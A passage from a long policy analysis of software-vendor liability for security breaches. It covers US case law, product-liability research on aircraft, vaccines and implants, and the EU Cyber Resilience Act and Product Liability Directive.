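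Surviving a motion to dismiss may not bring victims much money either. Victims of a large breach sued Accellion, another vendor of file-transfer software. Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit* reports that a federal judge in California let them sue as a class only for nominal damages, the token sum a court awards when a wrong has caused no proven loss. The victims then presented a new damages expert, but the judge refused to change the order. They could still sue individually for full damages, but few people have lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

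### Whether software is a product

Strict liability applies only to products, which US law has traditionally defined as physical goods. Courts have mostly treated software as a service, according to Biczók and colleagues, so plaintiffs generally have to prove negligence instead. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly defines software as a product.

Some US judges have begun to disagree with the traditional view. In 2022 a Florida trial court treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit by someone hit by a driver whom the app had allegedly distracted. In November 2023 a federal judge in California considered claims that social media apps had harmed children. She assessed the apps feature by feature and accepted that some features, including parental controls, could count as products. In May 2025, in a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims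 over a Character.AI chatbot to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed.

All of these cases concern death or injury, so they offer the dental practice little help. Even when something is clearly a product, the economic loss rule generally stops a buyer from using strict liability to recover purely financial losses. Florida applies the rule only in product cases, so a Florida business that persuades a court that software is a product could harm its own case by making the rule apply. A ransomware victim might argue that the attackers damaged its property by destroying its files, but Musser treats deleted data as a purely economic injury.

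### What regulators can do

The practice could complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct. In a 2015 case against the hotel group Wyndham, a federal appeals court accepted that poor security can be an unfair practice. The FTC has also acted against vendors. In 2016 the router maker ASUS agreed to 20 years of independent audits to settle charges over serious flaws in its products. Musser cites a review of 47 FTC cases that found a fairly consistent set of minimum security practices in the settlements, but notes that the agency acts only sporadically and that its authority over security is still in doubt.

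None of this compensates the practice for its losses. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ended the FTC's main way of winning refunds for consumers in federal court. The Securities and Exchange Commission protects a company's investors, not its customers. When it sued the software vendor SolarWinds over a 2020 breach, a judge let claims about misleading security statements continue but found that existing statutes don't impose security requirements as such. The agency dropped the case in November 2025.

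State attorneys general can win larger sums, but these are still small per victim. Law360's *Medical IT Co. Makes Data Breach Deal With Conn., Mich., NJ* describes a settlement of up to $10 million over a 2023 breach of medical data that affected 13.3 million people. If the states passed on the full $10 million, each person would get about 75 cents. Several government inquiries into Progress over MOVEit have formally closed, and none had led to enforcement by the company's mid-2026 filing. Regulators might well focus more on the practice than on its vendor, because the practice lost the patients' data.

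### The case for leaving it to contract

Defenders of present law argue that businesses can agree on who bears a risk and set the price accordingly. The Supreme Court made this argument in 1986 in *East River*, a case about defective ship turbines, and many state courts have followed it. The argument has considerable merit. An airline and a corner shop may run the same security program, but an outage costs the airline hundreds of millions of dollars and the shop a morning's sales. A vendor that owed both full compensation would have to investigate each buyer or charge the shop for the airline's risk. The airline knows what it stands to lose and can keep spare systems, buy insurance or pay extra for a higher cap on the vendor's liability. On this view, Delta chose to accept its contract, and a court that ignored the cap would give Delta protection it had not paid for.

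The argument is much weaker for the dental practice, which can't negotiate and can't tell whether a lower price reflects the risk it has accepted or worse code. This is why the Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed to stop powerful vendors from disclaiming all liability.

The bargaining argument is weakest for the patients, who have no contract with the vendor. Contracts may still link them indirectly, because the patients can sue the practice and the practice can bargain with the vendor, but a liability cap anywhere in the chain stops the claim from going further. Many people affected by the MOVEit hack were several contracts away from Progress, such as those whose pension fund had hired a contractor that used the program. Courts can't use the bargaining argument to reject these people's claims, so they rely on the fear of unlimited liability.

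That fear has some basis. If Progress had to pay $100 to each of 90 million people, the bill would be $9 billion, about nine times its yearly revenue. The third-party beneficiary claim would avoid this problem but do little for victims, because people who enforce someone else's contract generally have to accept its limits, including the cap.

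## Learning from liability for other products

Makers of aircraft, cars and vaccines have long faced liability claims that software vendors mostly escape. American courts began applying strict liability to products in the 1960s and 1970s, and the number of lawsuits grew sharply through the 1980s. If liability makes products safer, accident rates should have fallen as lawsuits increased.

The law professor George Priest looked for that effect in accident statistics from the 1970s and 1980s and found none. His figures covered whole categories of accident, including many accidents unrelated to product defects, so they could have hidden a small improvement. The single-industry studies on which Polinsky and Shavell base their doubts about liability had much the same result.

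| Product and researcher | How liability grew | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft (Craig; Martin) | Industry's cost of fighting and paying claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | Fatal accident rate kept falling, but more slowly than before |
| Motor vehicles, 1950–1988 (Graham) | More lawsuits over how badly vehicles protected people in crashes | No measurable effect on deaths |
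| Vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus (Manning) | Lawsuits rose from 2 a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87 | Vaccine stayed essentially the same |

None of these is a strong test. The aircraft studies compare different periods, and much else was changing at the time. Martin had also represented the manufacturer Beech before Congress. Vaccine makers had few safer designs to choose from. Graham also examined five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and found that makers responded mainly to protect their reputations and satisfy regulators. Liability was not necessary for any of the improvements, though it seems to have brought some sooner.

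### Planes that outlived their makers' liability

The US General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 allows a better test because it ended liability for some aircraft and left it in place for others. It barred product-liability claims against the makers of planes with fewer than 20 seats once a plane was 18 years old. About 70% of these planes were already that old, and the others reached that age one by one. Lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from a peak of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

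Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, linked the US aircraft register to accident records for 1982 to 2003. They sampled 10,000 aircraft that had been in an accident and 10,000 that had not, a total of 367,176 aircraft-years. They weighted the two groups to match the whole fleet, then compared planes older and younger than 18 years, before and after the law, allowing for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture.

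When makers' liability ended, a plane's yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11%, from 0.74% to 0.66%. The fall was almost the same among planes that turned 18 after the law passed. It disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, so turning 18 does not by itself explain it. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes showed a 15% fall that was not statistically significant. The journal version of the study puts the main result at about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

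The manufacturers can hardly have caused the improvement, since they had built these planes nearly two decades earlier. Pilots and owners, who had lost the right to sue, took more care. They cut night flying by about two-thirds and kept about 5% fewer of the planes in use, although these figures cover only two years after the law. They were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Moral hazard is the opposite tendency, to take less care when somebody else will pay for the harm.

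In Helland and Tabarrok's model, splitting the loss doesn't solve this problem. If an accident costs *L* and the maker pays a share *s* of it, a user considering one more precaution counts only (1 − *s*)*L* as the saving from preventing the accident, and the maker counts only *sL*. Full liability gives the maker the right incentive and the user none, no liability does the reverse, and any split leaves both with too little. This difficulty didn't arise in the two-vendor example because care was a single €2m purchase that a vendor either made or didn't. A vendor that can buy care in small amounts will stop too early if it bears only part of the loss.

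Negligence offers a partial way out, because a careful vendor's customers still bear the remaining loss and so keep their full reason to patch.

The study is evidence for ending claims over old products that the maker no longer controls. It cannot show how carefully makers would design new planes without liability, because they were still liable for each new plane for 18 years.

Liability can also affect safety by raising prices. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that liability expenses for small aircraft rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new planes by 90%. Pilots kept flying older planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some pilots bought homebuilt planes instead, which crash more often. These estimates depend on how much of the fall in sales was due to liability. Cessna's behaviour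 suggests that liability mattered. The company suspended most of its models in 1986, and after a 1994 law limited manufacturers' liability, it said it would restart three of them.

### Whether the lawsuits are worth their cost

Polinsky and Shavell use the vaccine as an example of how badly liability can turn out. Its price rose twentyfold, over a million fewer preschool children received it, and legal and administrative costs were about five dollars for each dollar that reached victims. They also consider the compensation less valuable because about 85% of Americans had health insurance, and a victim's insurer can often reclaim what it paid from any award.

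Legal costs also weaken the price signal by pushing the price too high. Suppose the expected harm from a product is *H*, buyers underestimate it by a fraction *λ*, and legal costs equal the money victims keep. Without liability, the cost buyers perceive is too low by *λH*. With liability, it is too high by (2 − *λ*)*H*/3. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the two errors do equal damage when *λ* is one half, so liability improves buyers' choices only if they miss more than half of the risk. Polinsky and Shavell think buyers of widely sold products are unlikely to miss that much, because the press covers the products' dangers. Software buyers quite plausibly do miss that much, because they can't see how hard the vendor looked for flaws.

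Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, object that the industry studies measured what happened when courts moved from negligence to strict liability, and that none estimated how safe products would be if injured people couldn't sue at all. This matters for software because its customers usually can't win even a negligence claim. If strict liability added little to negligence in the car industry, that is almost no evidence about what negligence would add where there is now close to no liability.

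Goldberg and Zipursky also argue that markets and regulators miss some dangers. Buyers can avoid a dangerous product only after they hear about it, and defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Lawsuits bring out evidence that reporters and regulators then use, and the risk of being exposed in a later trial may make regulators more diligent. They cite a 1983 study by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who interviewed executives of large firms and found that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, although it often gave firms no clear idea of what to change.

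Their other argument is that liability helps injured people even if it doesn't make products safer. A fine or a fall in sales punishes the company but pays the injured person nothing. Injured people also can't force an agency to take up their complaint, but if they have a valid claim, they can make the company answer it in court. In one of their examples, defective brakes leave a driver with $70,000 of uninsured losses. The driver settles for $60,000, of which the lawyer takes $20,000 and the insurer $10,000. The remaining $30,000 is $40,000 less than the driver lost, but it may matter a great deal to somebody who can't work.

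In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reply to their critics that they never proposed to abolish liability for every widely sold product. They point out that the critics cite no study in which product liability reduced accident rates and omit its legal costs from the comparison. They also doubt that lawsuits do much to hold companies accountable, since the company's insurer often pays and the victim's insurer often collects.

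The reply makes a strong case on cost, and nobody has produced the missing study. But the two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Goldberg and Zipursky accept that the evidence for liability without fault is modest at best, and Polinsky and Shavell expect liability to do more good where customers and regulators pay little attention. That describes the US market for dentists' booking software. Small planes must meet federal design and maintenance standards, and new drugs go through clinical trials, but no American agency checks booking software before it goes on sale. Polinsky and Shavell's argument against liability has more force in the EU, where the Cyber Resilience Act introduces such requirements.

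One of their objections hardly applies to software. About half of all US tort payments compensate for pain and suffering, which they say few people would choose to insure against, but a hacked business mostly claims for lost income and repairs.

### What happens to new products

Research on physical products suggests that liability's effect on innovation, which software vendors often warn would be negative, depends on how large and how predictable the liability is. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large US manufacturers in the 1980s by their spending on liability insurance. Higher liability costs were associated with more innovation at low to moderate levels and with less at very high levels. At the sample average, they were associated with 15% higher research spending relative to sales, mainly for research on products rather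 than manufacturing processes. Firms facing claims have a reason to invent safer designs. But the comparison is between different firms, and those developing risky new products might spend more on both research and insurance even if liability did not encourage research.

Liability can do damage, as it did in the medical implant industry. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. These large companies earned very little of their revenue from implants, so many stopped selling materials to makers of all kinds of implants.

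Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect using all US medical-device patents applied for between 1985 and 1995 and later granted. They left out jaw and breast implants, so the remaining implant makers had not caused the alarm. After 1990, patenting of implants fell by 36% compared with other medical devices. Approvals of new implants by the US Food and Drug Administration also fell. American firms' implant patents declined relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials abroad. The suppliers' own polymer research showed no drop, even at DuPont.

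Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in 1998, which shielded suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting began to recover gradually four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo present this recovery only as an illustration. They estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the value of any injuries that patients avoided.

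They say two conditions make this outcome likely, and both are common in software. The harm is hard to predict, and many of the firms buying the component are small enough to go bankrupt. If a mass attack ruined the maker of a booking program, its victims might turn to the cloud company that hosted it or the firm that supplied its database. Those suppliers could then decide that small medical customers weren't worth the risk.

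Herr, Morgus and colleagues (2022) propose in *Buying down risk* that software liability borrow a rule of thumb from the car industry, where the company whose name is on the car usually answers for how its parts work together. The business that sells the finished software would be responsible for all the code in it, including free open-source packages. But a car-parts maker can also be liable if the part itself is defective, so lawmakers would have to decide whether the same applies to suppliers of software components.

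Other evidence from medicine is more reassuring. A 2017 study by Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in US states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims, perhaps because doctors then had less reason to want devices that prevent injuries. Their *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* found that after lawsuits against leading device firms, the firms sued and others selling the same kind of device introduced fewer new products. The decline didn't spread to other kinds of device, and the firms' patenting did not slow.

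### What breach-notification laws achieved

The nearest evidence from computer security is about laws that require organisations to disclose breaches, not to pay for them. California's took effect in 2003, and most other states soon followed. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, used the different starting dates and Federal Trade Commission identity-theft data for 2002 to 2009. It estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

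That modest gain may be weak evidence about vendors, because a notice to patients names the dental practice and usually not the maker of its software. Some of the improvement could also come from people watching their bank accounts more closely after a notice, which would reduce fraud without making any system more secure. Polinsky and Shavell suggested that public databases of product problems would lead markets to punish unsafe firms, which would reduce the need for liability. The notification laws are a rough test of that idea, and they leave most of the problem unsolved.

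### What carries over to software

The aviation studies looked at accidents, whereas software breaches are often caused by attackers looking for the easiest target. When one vendor improves its security, some attacks may move to a rival, so total harm might stay the same even though the careful vendor's customers are safer. Industry-wide findings that liability had no effect, from Priest's accident statistics to Graham's count of road deaths, are therefore a weaker guide to software. A similar study of breaches could miss the benefit to the careful vendor, which is what matters if the aim is to stop careless rivals from winning. It could also credit liability with a fall in breaches that lasts only until attackers change their methods.

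Aircraft also tend to crash one at a time, so a manufacturer with thousands of planes in service can estimate next year's claims and include them in its prices. A software vendor may face no claims for years and then face thousands at once, as Progress did after the MOVEit attack. Viscusi and Moore's encouraging result for firms with low or moderate expected costs therefore applies poorly to software vendors, which can have low expected costs and still go bankrupt in a bad year. The implant study becomes more relevant, because fear of an unpredictable bill drove the suppliers away. But a mass attack gets more attention than scattered accidents, which strengthens Polinsky and Shavell's argument about reputation, at least for well-known vendors.

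Software changes weekly, so a vendor can still improve a program it sold years ago. Helland and Tabarrok's method worked only because a manufacturer could do so little about an 18-year-old plane. Their result is a poor argument for ending liability on old software while the vendor still controls its updates, but it fits better once owners maintain the product themselves. The vaccine study is an even weaker guide, because vaccine makers could not easily have produced a safer version. Graham's finding that liability sometimes hastened improvements matters more for software, since getting a fix to users a few weeks sooner can determine whether an attack succeeds.

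The problem of the ageing fleet also looks different for online services, because all subscribers move to the new version together, whatever it costs. A hospital that finds a new scanner too expensive may keep its old one for another decade, just as pilots kept their old planes.

The aviation study is the most relevant because software customers, like pilots, control part of the risk, in their case by installing patches. But pilots who take less care risk their own lives, and they know what a careful flight involves, while office staff may not know that a fix exists. American business customers already bear nearly all the cost of an attack, yet Verizon's figures suggest that this has not been enough to make them patch quickly.

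Making vendors pay could still make customers slower to install fixes, and the pilots' behaviour is a good reason to take that risk seriously. The risk is greatest for products such as servers and medical devices, whose owners decide when to install a fix, and smallest for browsers and other programs that update themselves.

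## Requiring security before sale: the EU Cyber Resilience Act

A customer can sue for damages only after an attack has done harm, and the case may take years. The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) instead sets security requirements that software must meet before it is sold, and public authorities enforce them whether or not an attack has happened. The Act places most of these duties on the vendor, which EU law calls the manufacturer. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are using. Their other duties start on 11 December 2027.

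The Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. Article 4 stops member states from blocking products that comply, and recital 13 rules out extra security requirements imposed by individual states as a condition of sale. Under Article 5, governments can still set additional security requirements for software they buy for themselves.

### Which products the Act covers

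Under Article 2, the Act covers hardware and software whose normal or foreseeable use involves a data connection to a device or network. It covers only products supplied in the EU as part of a business, but the manufacturer need not charge for them. A free app counts if its maker earns money from users' data. An American company selling in the EU has the same duties as a French one. Medical devices, cars and certified aircraft equipment are exempt because they have their own security rules.

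It is less clear which online services the Act covers. Article 3 treats remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for that software and the product can't perform one of its functions without it. A booking program that a dental practice installs on its computers falls under the Act, along with the vendor's server that stores the appointments. A booking service that staff open in a web browser probably does not. Recital 12 leaves such services to the NIS 2 Directive, a separate EU security law that generally applies to cloud providers of medium size or larger. A small vendor whose software runs only in a browser may escape both laws, even though it has little reputation to lose.

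### What the product must do

Annex I lists the essential requirements. Part I covers the product itself, which must provide a level of security appropriate to the risks. Article 13 requires manufacturers to assess those risks in writing and keep the assessment up to date. They must then sell the product with secure default settings, control who can access it, protect its data, and limit the ways an attacker can get in and the damage they can do.

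Manufacturers must also sell their products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Article 3 defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical conditions. More flaws meet that definition as exploits get cheaper, so this requirement, unlike a Common Criteria certificate, gets stricter without any change to the law.

The word "known" is a weakness, because a vendor that doesn't look for flaws knows of few. Two other duties make it harder for a vendor to claim it didn't know. Part II of Annex I requires regular security tests, and Article 13(5) requires due diligence on components from other suppliers, for which recital 34 suggests checking public databases of flaws. A vendor can hardly claim not to know of a flaw listed in a public database, but it can still put little effort into finding new ones.

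Part II deals with what happens after the sale. Manufacturers must fix flaws "without delay", distribute the fixes free of charge and, where technically feasible, keep them separate from updates that add features. Customers who distrust new features then have less reason to put off a security fix. Part I requires automatic security updates by default where they suit the product, with an easy way to opt out. Lbath and colleagues cite a measurement in which this default was associated with a two-week difference in patching times. The Act doesn't define "without delay" in days, so authorities and courts will have to decide how long a vendor may take when a model can write the exploit in hours.

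These duties last for a support period, which must match the product's expected period of use and be at least five years unless that period is shorter. Under Recital 60, routers, operating systems and industrial control systems should have longer support periods. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years. A vendor may stop fixing old versions of a program if customers can move to the latest one without paying for it or for new equipment (Article 13(10)).

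### Who checks

How much outside checking a product needs depends on its main function, so a shopping app with a built-in browser does not count as a browser (Article 7).

| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Booking programs, most apps | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Browsers, operating systems, password managers, routers, baby monitors | The manufacturer if it fully applies recognised standards, otherwise an outside body |
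| Important, class II | Firewalls, and software that runs several virtual computers on one machine | An outside body, or an EU certification scheme where one exists |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart-meter gateways | As for class II, unless the Commission makes an EU certificate compulsory |

A manufacturer that assesses its own product compiles a technical file, which includes the risk assessment and test reports. It then signs a declaration that the product complies and adds the CE marking, also found on toys and phone chargers. For software, the marking goes on the declaration or the product's website (Article 30). No outsider needs to review the file before the product goes on sale, but the manufacturer must keep it available to authorities for at least ten years.

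Manufacturers choose their own outside assessors, called notified bodies, which raises the conflict of interest that Anderson saw in Common Criteria. The Act contains some protection against shopping around. A notified body may not tie its assessors' pay to the results, and when it refuses a product, it must tell other bodies that assess similar products (Articles 39 and 49). A manufacturer also cannot apply to two bodies at once for the same examination, though it can still start with the one that has the most lenient reputation.

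European standards organisations write harmonised standards that turn the Act's broad requirements into technical detail, and a product that meets them is presumed to comply (Article 27). If a standard is missing, the maker of a class I product must go to a notified body, so late standards would leave makers of browsers, routers and operating systems all seeking assessment at once. The Commission can write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver, and under Article 35 member states are to try to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026. Makers of ordinary products may assess themselves with or without a standard, but without one they have less idea of what an authority will accept.

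The CE marking solves only part of the problem Akerlof described in the used-car market, where buyers can't judge quality before they buy. It should remove the worst products, but a vendor that barely complies carries the same marking as one that spends far more on security. Buyers can learn more from the support period, because the manufacturer must state the month and year it ends at the time of purchase. A buyer could then see that one router gets eight years of fixes and its rival five. National authorities will also publish average support periods for each type of product (Article 52(16)).

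### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

Article 14 applies to two kinds of event. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a flaw for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. The other is a severe incident affecting the product's security, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel that delivers updates. The deadlines appear on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page about reporting:

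| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | One month after the full notification |

The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to the national incident-response team of the country where the manufacturer makes its security decisions. That team passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do about it. This warning is probably more useful to a customer such as a dental practice than the report is. If the manufacturer is slow to warn users, the national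 team can do so instead.

The reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack. Under Commission guidance published on 27 July 2026, a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) on cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the Act. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to rely on it to interpret the rules consistently (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

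Progress Software learned of the attack on MOVEit on the evening of 28 May 2023. If what it knew then had counted as awareness under today's rules, the early warning would have been due by the evening of 29 May and the full notification by the evening of 31 May. The final report would have been due two weeks after a remedy became available, so a manufacturer that never produces a remedy never reaches that deadline.

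Demonstrating a flaw does not start the reporting deadline, because Recital 68 excludes flaws that people find in good-faith testing. Mozilla would therefore not have had to report the unpublished Firefox flaw that Epoch AI's team found. A vendor may know of a dangerous flaw and have no duty to report it, which is a problem for the law on known but unfixed flaws. The rule also gives careless vendors a reason not to investigate, since a company that ignores its customers' complaints may never reach the reasonable degree of certainty needed to trigger reporting. Article 15 partly addresses this problem by letting anyone report a flaw. If a customer or researcher reports one that attackers are using, the national team must inform the manufacturer, which can then hardly deny knowing about it.

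Proving that a report came late will be harder. Markovic (2026) confirmed in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was running by mid-September, but according to cyberresilienceact.eu, the platform does not record when the manufacturer became aware of a vulnerability. An authority would have to find that out from the company's own records.

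Most of the Act will not apply to a product that was on the market before 11 December 2027 unless the manufacturer substantially modifies it after that date. Article 69(3) makes an exception for the reporting duty in Article 14, which covers every product within the Act's scope, however old. The duty does not end with the support period, so a manufacturer must report attacks on a router it stopped updating years ago. According to recital 66, authorities need an overview of exploited flaws because most products are on sale across the whole EU. Reporting can also help owners of unsupported devices, who will get no fix but can disconnect the device once warned.

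For the 15 months before December 2027, the Act requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that criminals are using, and to tell users, but not to fix the flaws.

The reports could eventually provide missing evidence on whether AI has made criminals faster, because manufacturers often see attacks that do not appear on public lists. But ENISA has two years to submit its first analysis of trends to the Cooperation Group, a body set up under the NIS 2 Directive, and the Commission's own review of the platform is not due until 11 September 2028.

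### What the fines do to the sums

Each member state names one or more market-surveillance authorities, the kind of agency that already removes unsafe toys from sale. They can demand a manufacturer's internal documents on design and testing (Article 53), which a hacked customer would struggle to get. If a product presents a significant risk and breaks the rules, the authority can order the manufacturer to fix it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Authorities in other member states then do the same unless a government or the Commission objects (Article 54). Authorities must run joint checks on categories of product, and may buy samples under a false identity (Article 60). In an emergency, if national authorities have not acted effectively, the Commission can itself order a product off the market.

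National authorities can also fine manufacturers up to €15m or 2.5% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the essential requirements or their main duties, including the duty to report (Article 64). The maximum fines are lower for breaches of other duties, such as those of importers, and for misleading an authority.

In the two-vendor example, the careless vendor saves €2m a year. A €15m fine offsets that saving only if carelessness raises the yearly chance of being fined by 2 ÷ 15, or about 13 percentage points. Once turnover passes €600m, the percentage rule sets a higher maximum fine. A vendor with €2bn in sales faces a maximum of €50m, so an increase of four percentage points would be enough.

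Authorities need not impose the maximum fine, and Article 64(5) requires them to consider the company's size and the gravity of the breach. If the fine were €3m, the chance of being fined would have to rise by 67 percentage points to offset the savings from skimping on security. If it were less than €2m, skimping would be profitable even if the company were fined every year.

If an authority acted only after mass attacks and never fined the careful vendor, it would have to impose the full €15m fine after at least two out of every three attacks to make carelessness unprofitable, since the careless vendor suffers a mass attack in 20% of years. Before exploits became cheap, when the chance was 2%, a top fine after every attack would have cost that vendor an average of €0.3m a year, far less than it saved. Authorities can do better by also inspecting products that nobody has attacked yet, because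 the chance of a fine then depends on how often they inspect, though nobody can estimate that chance until inspections begin.

A fine can add to the incentive that liability creates. If carelessness raised the annual chance of a €15m fine by five percentage points, it would cost the vendor an expected €0.75m a year. Under strict liability, the share of harm the vendor would have to bear for care to be profitable would then fall from 27% to about 17%. A sales ban can cost the vendor more than fines or liability. If a ban cost it €40m in profit, a five-point rise in the chance of a ban would be enough by itself to make care profitable. Neither fines nor sales bans compensate the people an attack has harmed, whose claims fall mainly under the new Product Liability Directive.

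### Open-source developers and small firms

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use, change and share for free, and most commercial programs contain a good deal of it. Suppose the vendor of the dental booking program builds in a volunteer's free component for reading calendar files. The volunteer has no duties under the Act, because recital 18 does not treat sharing free software as a commercial activity if its maker isn't making money from it. Donations don't change this if they are not meant to produce a profit. The vendor is responsible for the whole product, including the calendar component.

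This is close to the car-industry rule that Herr and colleagues proposed, and it settles a question their proposal left open. A company that sells a component separately is itself a manufacturer with the full set of duties, while a volunteer who gives one away has none. Lawmakers might want that distinction because volunteers, who earn nothing, have even less reason to stay than the suppliers who withdrew from the medical implant industry.

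The Act has a category between volunteers and vendors called the open-source steward, an organisation, often a foundation, that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with authorities, and report exploited flaws and severe incidents to the extent of its role in the software (Article 24). It can't put a CE marking on the software, and authorities can't fine it for any breach. The European Parliament and Council call this regime "light-touch and tailor-made". The regime doesn't cover companies that make money from open-source software, although the maker of an open-source browser may assess its compliance itself if it publishes the technical file (Article 32(5)).

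A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a free component must tell whoever maintains it and share any fix it has written (Article 13(6)). This helps everyone who uses the component, but the published fix also exposes every product that has not yet adopted it. The duty does more good if other vendors know what their products contain, so Annex I also requires a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components.

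Small firms get help with the process but must meet the same security requirements. Exempting them from those requirements would have left out the little-known programs that cheap exploits have made worth attacking. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10m in yearly turnover or assets can use a shorter form for the technical file. Authorities cannot fine them for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, but can for missing the 72-hour one. As published in 2024, Article 64(10) applies this exemption to the wrong paragraphs, omitting the one that sets the fine, but recital 120 makes the intention clear.

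These concessions probably don't remove the disadvantage of being small, because most compliance work costs about the same however many copies a company sells. If keeping the file and running the process cost a hypothetical €50,000 a year, a vendor with 500 customers would have to recover €100 from each, and one with 500,000 customers would have to recover 10 cents.

### Objections and replies

Critics say the Act will produce paperwork instead of security. That is a fair criticism for ordinary products, because the vendor writes the documentation and nobody has to read it. Paperwork that costs careful and careless vendors the same amount does nothing to narrow the gap between them. Only checks on the product do that, so the objection depends on whether authorities will test software or just ask for the documents.

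Some of the paperwork is security work, however. *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU’s new vulnerability reporting mandates* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes Doc McConnell, head of policy at the product-security company Finite State, who says many companies lack accurate inventories of the software in their products. His employer sells help with this, but the problem is real, because a vendor without an inventory can't tell within a day whether a newly attacked component is in its product.

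Manufacturers also feared that routine fixes would count as substantial modifications and force them to repeat their assessments. Recital 39 already normally excludes security updates that don't change the product's purpose. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* welcomes the July guidance for reducing that risk further. The coalition represents the industry and had raised the concern.

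A more serious objection is that the reporting platform collects details of unfixed flaws in one place. A thief or a hostile government that broke into it would have a list of attacks that work. The usual reply is that criminals are already using every flaw on it, but this is only partly reassuring because a flaw known to one gang is much less dangerous than a flaw known to fifty. AI increases the danger, because even a rough description of a flaw would show a model where to look.

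The Act limits how much information the platform holds. The first warning need only identify the exploited flaw and, where relevant, the countries where the product is on sale. The 72-hour notification requires only general information, but it must still describe the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, often before a fix exists. In exceptional cases, national teams can delay passing on a report. A separate regulation sets the conditions for this, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). Whether the notifications contain too much detail depends on how well ENISA protects the platform.

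The Act can't change the behaviour of vendors that have not heard of it. According to The IT Nerd, most manufacturers had focused on the 2027 deadline and not on the reporting deadline about three weeks away. The Commission's guidance, which contains 67 examples according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*, came out less than seven weeks before reporting began. More vendors should learn of the Act as importers and business customers start asking for the CE marking. Small firms that sell directly to customers who don't know to ask will probably be the last to learn of it.

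Sellers outside the EU pose the hardest problem for a law meant to stop careless vendors from undercutting careful ones. For a physical product, Article 19 requires the EU importer to check the marking and the paperwork before selling it. A program downloaded from a company outside the EU may have no importer. An online marketplace that only connects buyer and seller is not responsible either (recital 78), and Article 18 allows but does not require a foreign manufacturer to appoint a representative in the EU.

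An authority can still ban the product and impose a fine, but it may be unable to collect from a company with no staff or property in Europe. Large foreign vendors have reason to comply because they could lose European subsidiaries, bank accounts and customers. A small vendor with no staff or property there can ignore a fine as long as European customers can still download its software.

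## Making vendors pay after harm: the EU Product Liability Directive

Compensation for people harmed by an attack comes mainly through a separate law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It replaces a 1985 directive that made manufacturers strictly liable for defective goods but left it unclear whether software counted. Article 4 of the new directive lists software as a product. The new rules cover products first supplied in the EU after 9 December 2026, according to the official text reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*. Products first supplied earlier stay under the 1985 directive.

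The directive covers software however the customer gets it (recital 13). A booking service that staff open in a browser is a product under the directive, though the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) probably does not cover it. A free app is also a product if a business supplies it. The directive treats open-source code much as the CRA does. Volunteers are exempt, and a manufacturer is liable for defects in the free code it builds into its product (recital 15). Ordinary updates do not bring an old product under the new rules. A router that its maker supplied in November 2026 stays under the old rules unless a later update modifies it substantially, for example by changing its purpose and adding new risks.

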